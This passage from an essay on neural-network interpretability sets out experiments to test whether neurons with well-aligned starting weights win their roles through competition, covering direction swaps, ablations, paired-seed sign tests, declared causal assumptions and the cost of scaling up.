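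If neuron 12's starting weights were moved to neuron 400, neuron 400 would take over neuron 12's role every time. This would not show which property of the weights was the cause, because direction, norm and every other property would have moved together.

To test direction, the experiment has to separate it from the other properties. If each neuron's incoming weights are written as w = us, where u is their length and s their direction, the exchange gives

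w₁₂ = u₁₂ s₄₀₀ and w₄₀₀ = u₄₀₀ s₁₂

and leaves the offsets and outgoing weights alone. Both neurons should push the output the same way, because the useful direction depends on a neuron's outgoing weights. A direction that suits a neuron favouring "cat" may be a bad one for a neuron favouring "plane".

The result also depends on whether the two neurons have the same norm. Suppose neuron A starts with incoming and outgoing lengths of 2 and a cosine of 0.1 with the useful direction, while neuron B starts with lengths of 1 and a cosine of 0. By Tsikouras and colleagues' formula, A ends up with 83 per cent of the work. If the neurons exchange directions but keep their lengths, A still ends up with 77 per cent. Alignment affects the split, but a researcher who recorded only the winner would miss this because A wins both times. Researchers can use pairs with equal norms to test whether alignment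 matters at all, then use pairs with unequal norms to test whether alignment or norm matters more.

### Raising, removing and holding

A researcher can raise a neuron's alignment by rotating its incoming weight vector towards the useful direction while keeping its length fixed. The new alignment should stay within the range that occurs naturally. With 1,024 inputs, the cosines between random starting weights and the useful direction have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the best of 250 neurons typically reaches about 0.09. Raising a cosine to 0.1 therefore tests differences of roughly natural size, whereas raising it to 0.5 would show only what alignment could do at levels far above those in a randomly initialised network.

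Even a small rotation can have a large effect. If four neurons push the output in the same direction, with starting weights of the size Pinson used and cosines of 0, the same formula gives each neuron 25 per cent of the total contribution. Raising one neuron's cosine to 0.1 increases its share to 78 per cent and reduces the others to 7 per cent each. Those losses are the evidence of competition, because the other three would end up as strong as before if alignment were an independent advantage.

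A researcher can remove the likely winners by holding them at zero from the first training step, as Singh and colleagues did with attention heads. These runs should be compared with runs that lose the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If performance stays normal, that would show that other neurons can fill in, as they did in the mice whose high-CREB neurons died before training. To distinguish competition from a quota, the researcher also has to check which neurons filled in.

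Holding the error signal fixed takes more care, because freezing the losers' errors at their early values would stop those errors from shrinking as the losers learned. The losers might then keep growing whichever account was right. It's better to hold only the winners' part of the signal fixed, by freezing the winners' weights just before the error starts to fall and continuing to train the rest. The losers' own learning can still reduce the error, but the winners' learning no longer does. The run is identical to an ordinary one until the freeze, so any later difference comes from the weight updates the winners missed.

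### The closest existing test

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses the opposite method to exchange neurons' roles. It rescales each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the neuron's direction or its contribution to the output. A larger outgoing weight makes the incoming weights change direction faster, so the rescaling changes how the neuron learns.

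In one experiment, eight neurons learned to imitate a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction, and each supplied an eighth of the output. When the balance between incoming and outgoing weights was the same in every neuron, they all learned the target and kept equal shares. Wang then gave one neuron a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and gave the other seven small outgoing weights and large incoming weights. The first neuron learned the whole target, and the contributions of the other seven shrank towards zero. The two versions of the network made identical predictions at the start of training and approached the same predictions at the end.

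Wang proves that this outcome follows if the imbalance is large enough and the neurons start within 60 degrees of the target. In the proof, as the favoured neuron fits the target, it removes the error that would have turned the other neurons towards the target.

In a second experiment, eight neurons with different starting directions learned two targets. Wang gave the advantage to neurons 1 and 4, then to neurons 2 and 3, without changing any neuron's direction or initial contribution. In all 20 paired seeds, the favoured neurons learned the two targets. But when Wang favoured neurons 1 and 2, which both started nearer the first target, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second target, so direction still mattered.

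This is strong evidence that the balance of a neuron's weights can determine its role, but weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary networks, because the imbalance in the first experiment was very large. The favoured neuron's outgoing weight was about 256 times as long as its incoming weights, and the ratio was reversed in the others. At the start, the favoured neuron therefore turned about 65,000 times as fast as the others in response to the same error. Competition is part of the proof, but Wang didn't test it separately with an intervention such as exchanging directions, removing the likely winners or freezing them partway through.

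### Choosing likely winners and measuring roles

The researcher needs a rule for identifying likely winners, and should settle on it using separate runs. The rule doesn't have to be perfect. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how consistently each responded to one part of speech. The ranking after 5 per cent of training correlated at 0.41 with the final ranking, which would be useful for choosing candidates but not for explaining why some features did better.

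The measure of a neuron's final role must not repeat the property that the experiment changed. If "specialised" meant only "well aligned at the end", raising a neuron's starting alignment could make it count as specialised even if it never learned anything. A neuron should count as specialised only if it passes two tests on new inputs, one for its tuning and one for its function. The tuning score needs a chance baseline, such as the random directions that Abedsoltan and colleagues used. The function test could resample the neuron's activation and measure how much this harms performance on the classes that its tuning suggests.

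The size of a neuron's outgoing weights can't replace the function test. In the networks that spread a computation over many neurons, *Grokking Can Be Steered* kept accuracy high with far fewer neurons when it removed neurons based on their measured effects than when it removed those with the smallest outgoing weights.

### Counting runs, not neurons

Each random seed should give a pair of runs that differ only in the intervention, with the same starting weights, data order and other random choices. Some pairs should have no intervention, because small rounding differences can make otherwise identical runs diverge. Others should have a sham intervention, such as rotating the chosen neurons by the same angle as the real intervention but in a random direction that leaves their alignment unchanged.

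Suppose a researcher trains a pair of runs from each of 20 seeds and raises the alignment of ten random neurons in one run of each pair. In 15 pairs, those neurons take a larger share of the roles in the run where their alignment was raised. If raising alignment did nothing, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least 15 in favour would be 21,700/2²⁰, or about 0.021. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so the two-sided p-value of this sign test is about 0.04. For 14 pairs out of 20, it would be about 0.12.

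Counting the ten neurons in each run separately would wrongly give 200 results, and comparing neurons within a run would exaggerate the effect. In the example with four neurons, the raised neuron ends up 71 percentage points ahead of its neighbours, but raising it increased its own share by only 53 points. The other 18 points come from its neighbours losing share.

If the intervention's true success rate is 75 per cent, a test on 20 pairs has only about a 62 per cent chance of reaching the 15 successes needed for significance. With 40 pairs, the chance of a significant result rises to about 90 per cent. If the researcher runs all four interventions and wants to keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5 per cent, a simple correction requires p < 0.0125 for each, or at least 16 successes in 20 pairs.

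The researcher should write down the predictions, the measure of a role and the number of runs before training begins. Otherwise it is easy to reconcile a mixed result with the claimed mechanism afterwards. If the chosen neurons gain roles but no other neurons lose any, for example, a supporter of competition could say that the network had spare capacity. That might be true, but testing it would need a new experiment, perhaps with narrower layers.

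### Assumptions to declare

Even a well-run intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. In a May 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state these assumptions, as economists usually do. Their main complaint is that researchers report a good score, such as a large ablation effect, without explaining why it would identify the proposed mechanism rather than another.

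Lin and Liu examined ten papers on the inner workings of networks. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Two people judged each paper in a second sample of 30 and again found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of those 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the judges' disagreements were settled.

These figures are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers by hand, and one person judged them. In the second audit, the judges read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where a section from the main text would rarely appear, so a result of zero out of 30 was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu acknowledge both limits and say their argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is. I think that's right, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

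Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable. They ask researchers to name the estimand (the exact quantity an experiment is meant to measure) and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

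If the experiment raises the alignment of chosen neurons, the quantity to estimate could be the average change in their share of the roles between paired runs. Exchanging directions alone would not show whether competition or independent advantage explains the result.

A study of this kind should declare at least these assumptions:

1. Exchanging directions changes alignment and nothing else that matters. This can't be exactly true, because a ReLU neuron's direction also determines which inputs activate it. One check is to exchange directions between neurons that are equally well aligned but respond to different inputs. If their roles change too, alignment is not the whole explanation.
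2. The useful direction at the start is the one that matters later. Pinson's theory allows it to move, so the researcher should measure alignment at several early steps and see whether the conclusion changes.
3. Runs do not affect one another. Causal inference usually assumes that treating one unit leaves the others alone. Competition between neurons violates this within a run, which is another reason to compare whole runs.
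4. The function test finds the neurons that the network uses. Because some neurons may be redundant, the researcher should remove groups as well as single neurons.
5. The result applies to other widths, data sets and training methods. The only real test of this is to repeat the experiment with some of them.

Lin and Liu also ask researchers to say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. If the first assumption failed, for example, the experiment would still show that a neuron's starting direction affects its role, but not that alignment is the reason.

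The claim that a neuron won because it was well aligned is about what would have happened in the same run if the neuron had been badly aligned. Joshi and colleagues regard claims of this kind as very hard to verify. Such claims are easier to test in networks than in mice, because a researcher can restart a training run from the same seed and change one thing, but can't return a mouse to its state before learning.

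### Cost and scale

Each seed needs one ordinary run, four intervention runs and four matched control runs, so 20 seeds take 180 runs. At seven minutes per run, as in Singh and colleagues' small transformers, the experiment takes 21 hours on one laptop. Training a large language model 180 times would probably be too expensive.

To reduce computation, a researcher could start with the exchange of directions and stop if it had no effect, since that would count against both accounts in which alignment causes selection. Paired runs could also branch from a saved copy partway through training, so that the earlier training is run only once. But those runs can only test causes that act after the branch, and some neurons may already have been selected by then.

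Such experiments will therefore mostly use small networks, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results will carry over to larger ones. Pinson's predictions were less clear with a larger training set. In a deep network, the inputs to a layer change while it learns, so the useful direction probably moves much more than in a network with one hidden layer. In a large language model, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and could be selected for one role but not another. Findings from the mouse amygdala are also a reason for caution, since excitability decided which neurons joined a new memory but not which ones held it after the mice had trained again a day later.

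Testing networks of increasing size would be more informative than testing one small network. If exchanging directions swapped the neurons' roles in nearly every pair at each width and depth, that would give some reason to expect the same in a network too large to test. If the effect faded as the networks grew, alignment might still explain which neurons specialise in small networks, but large ones would need a different explanation.
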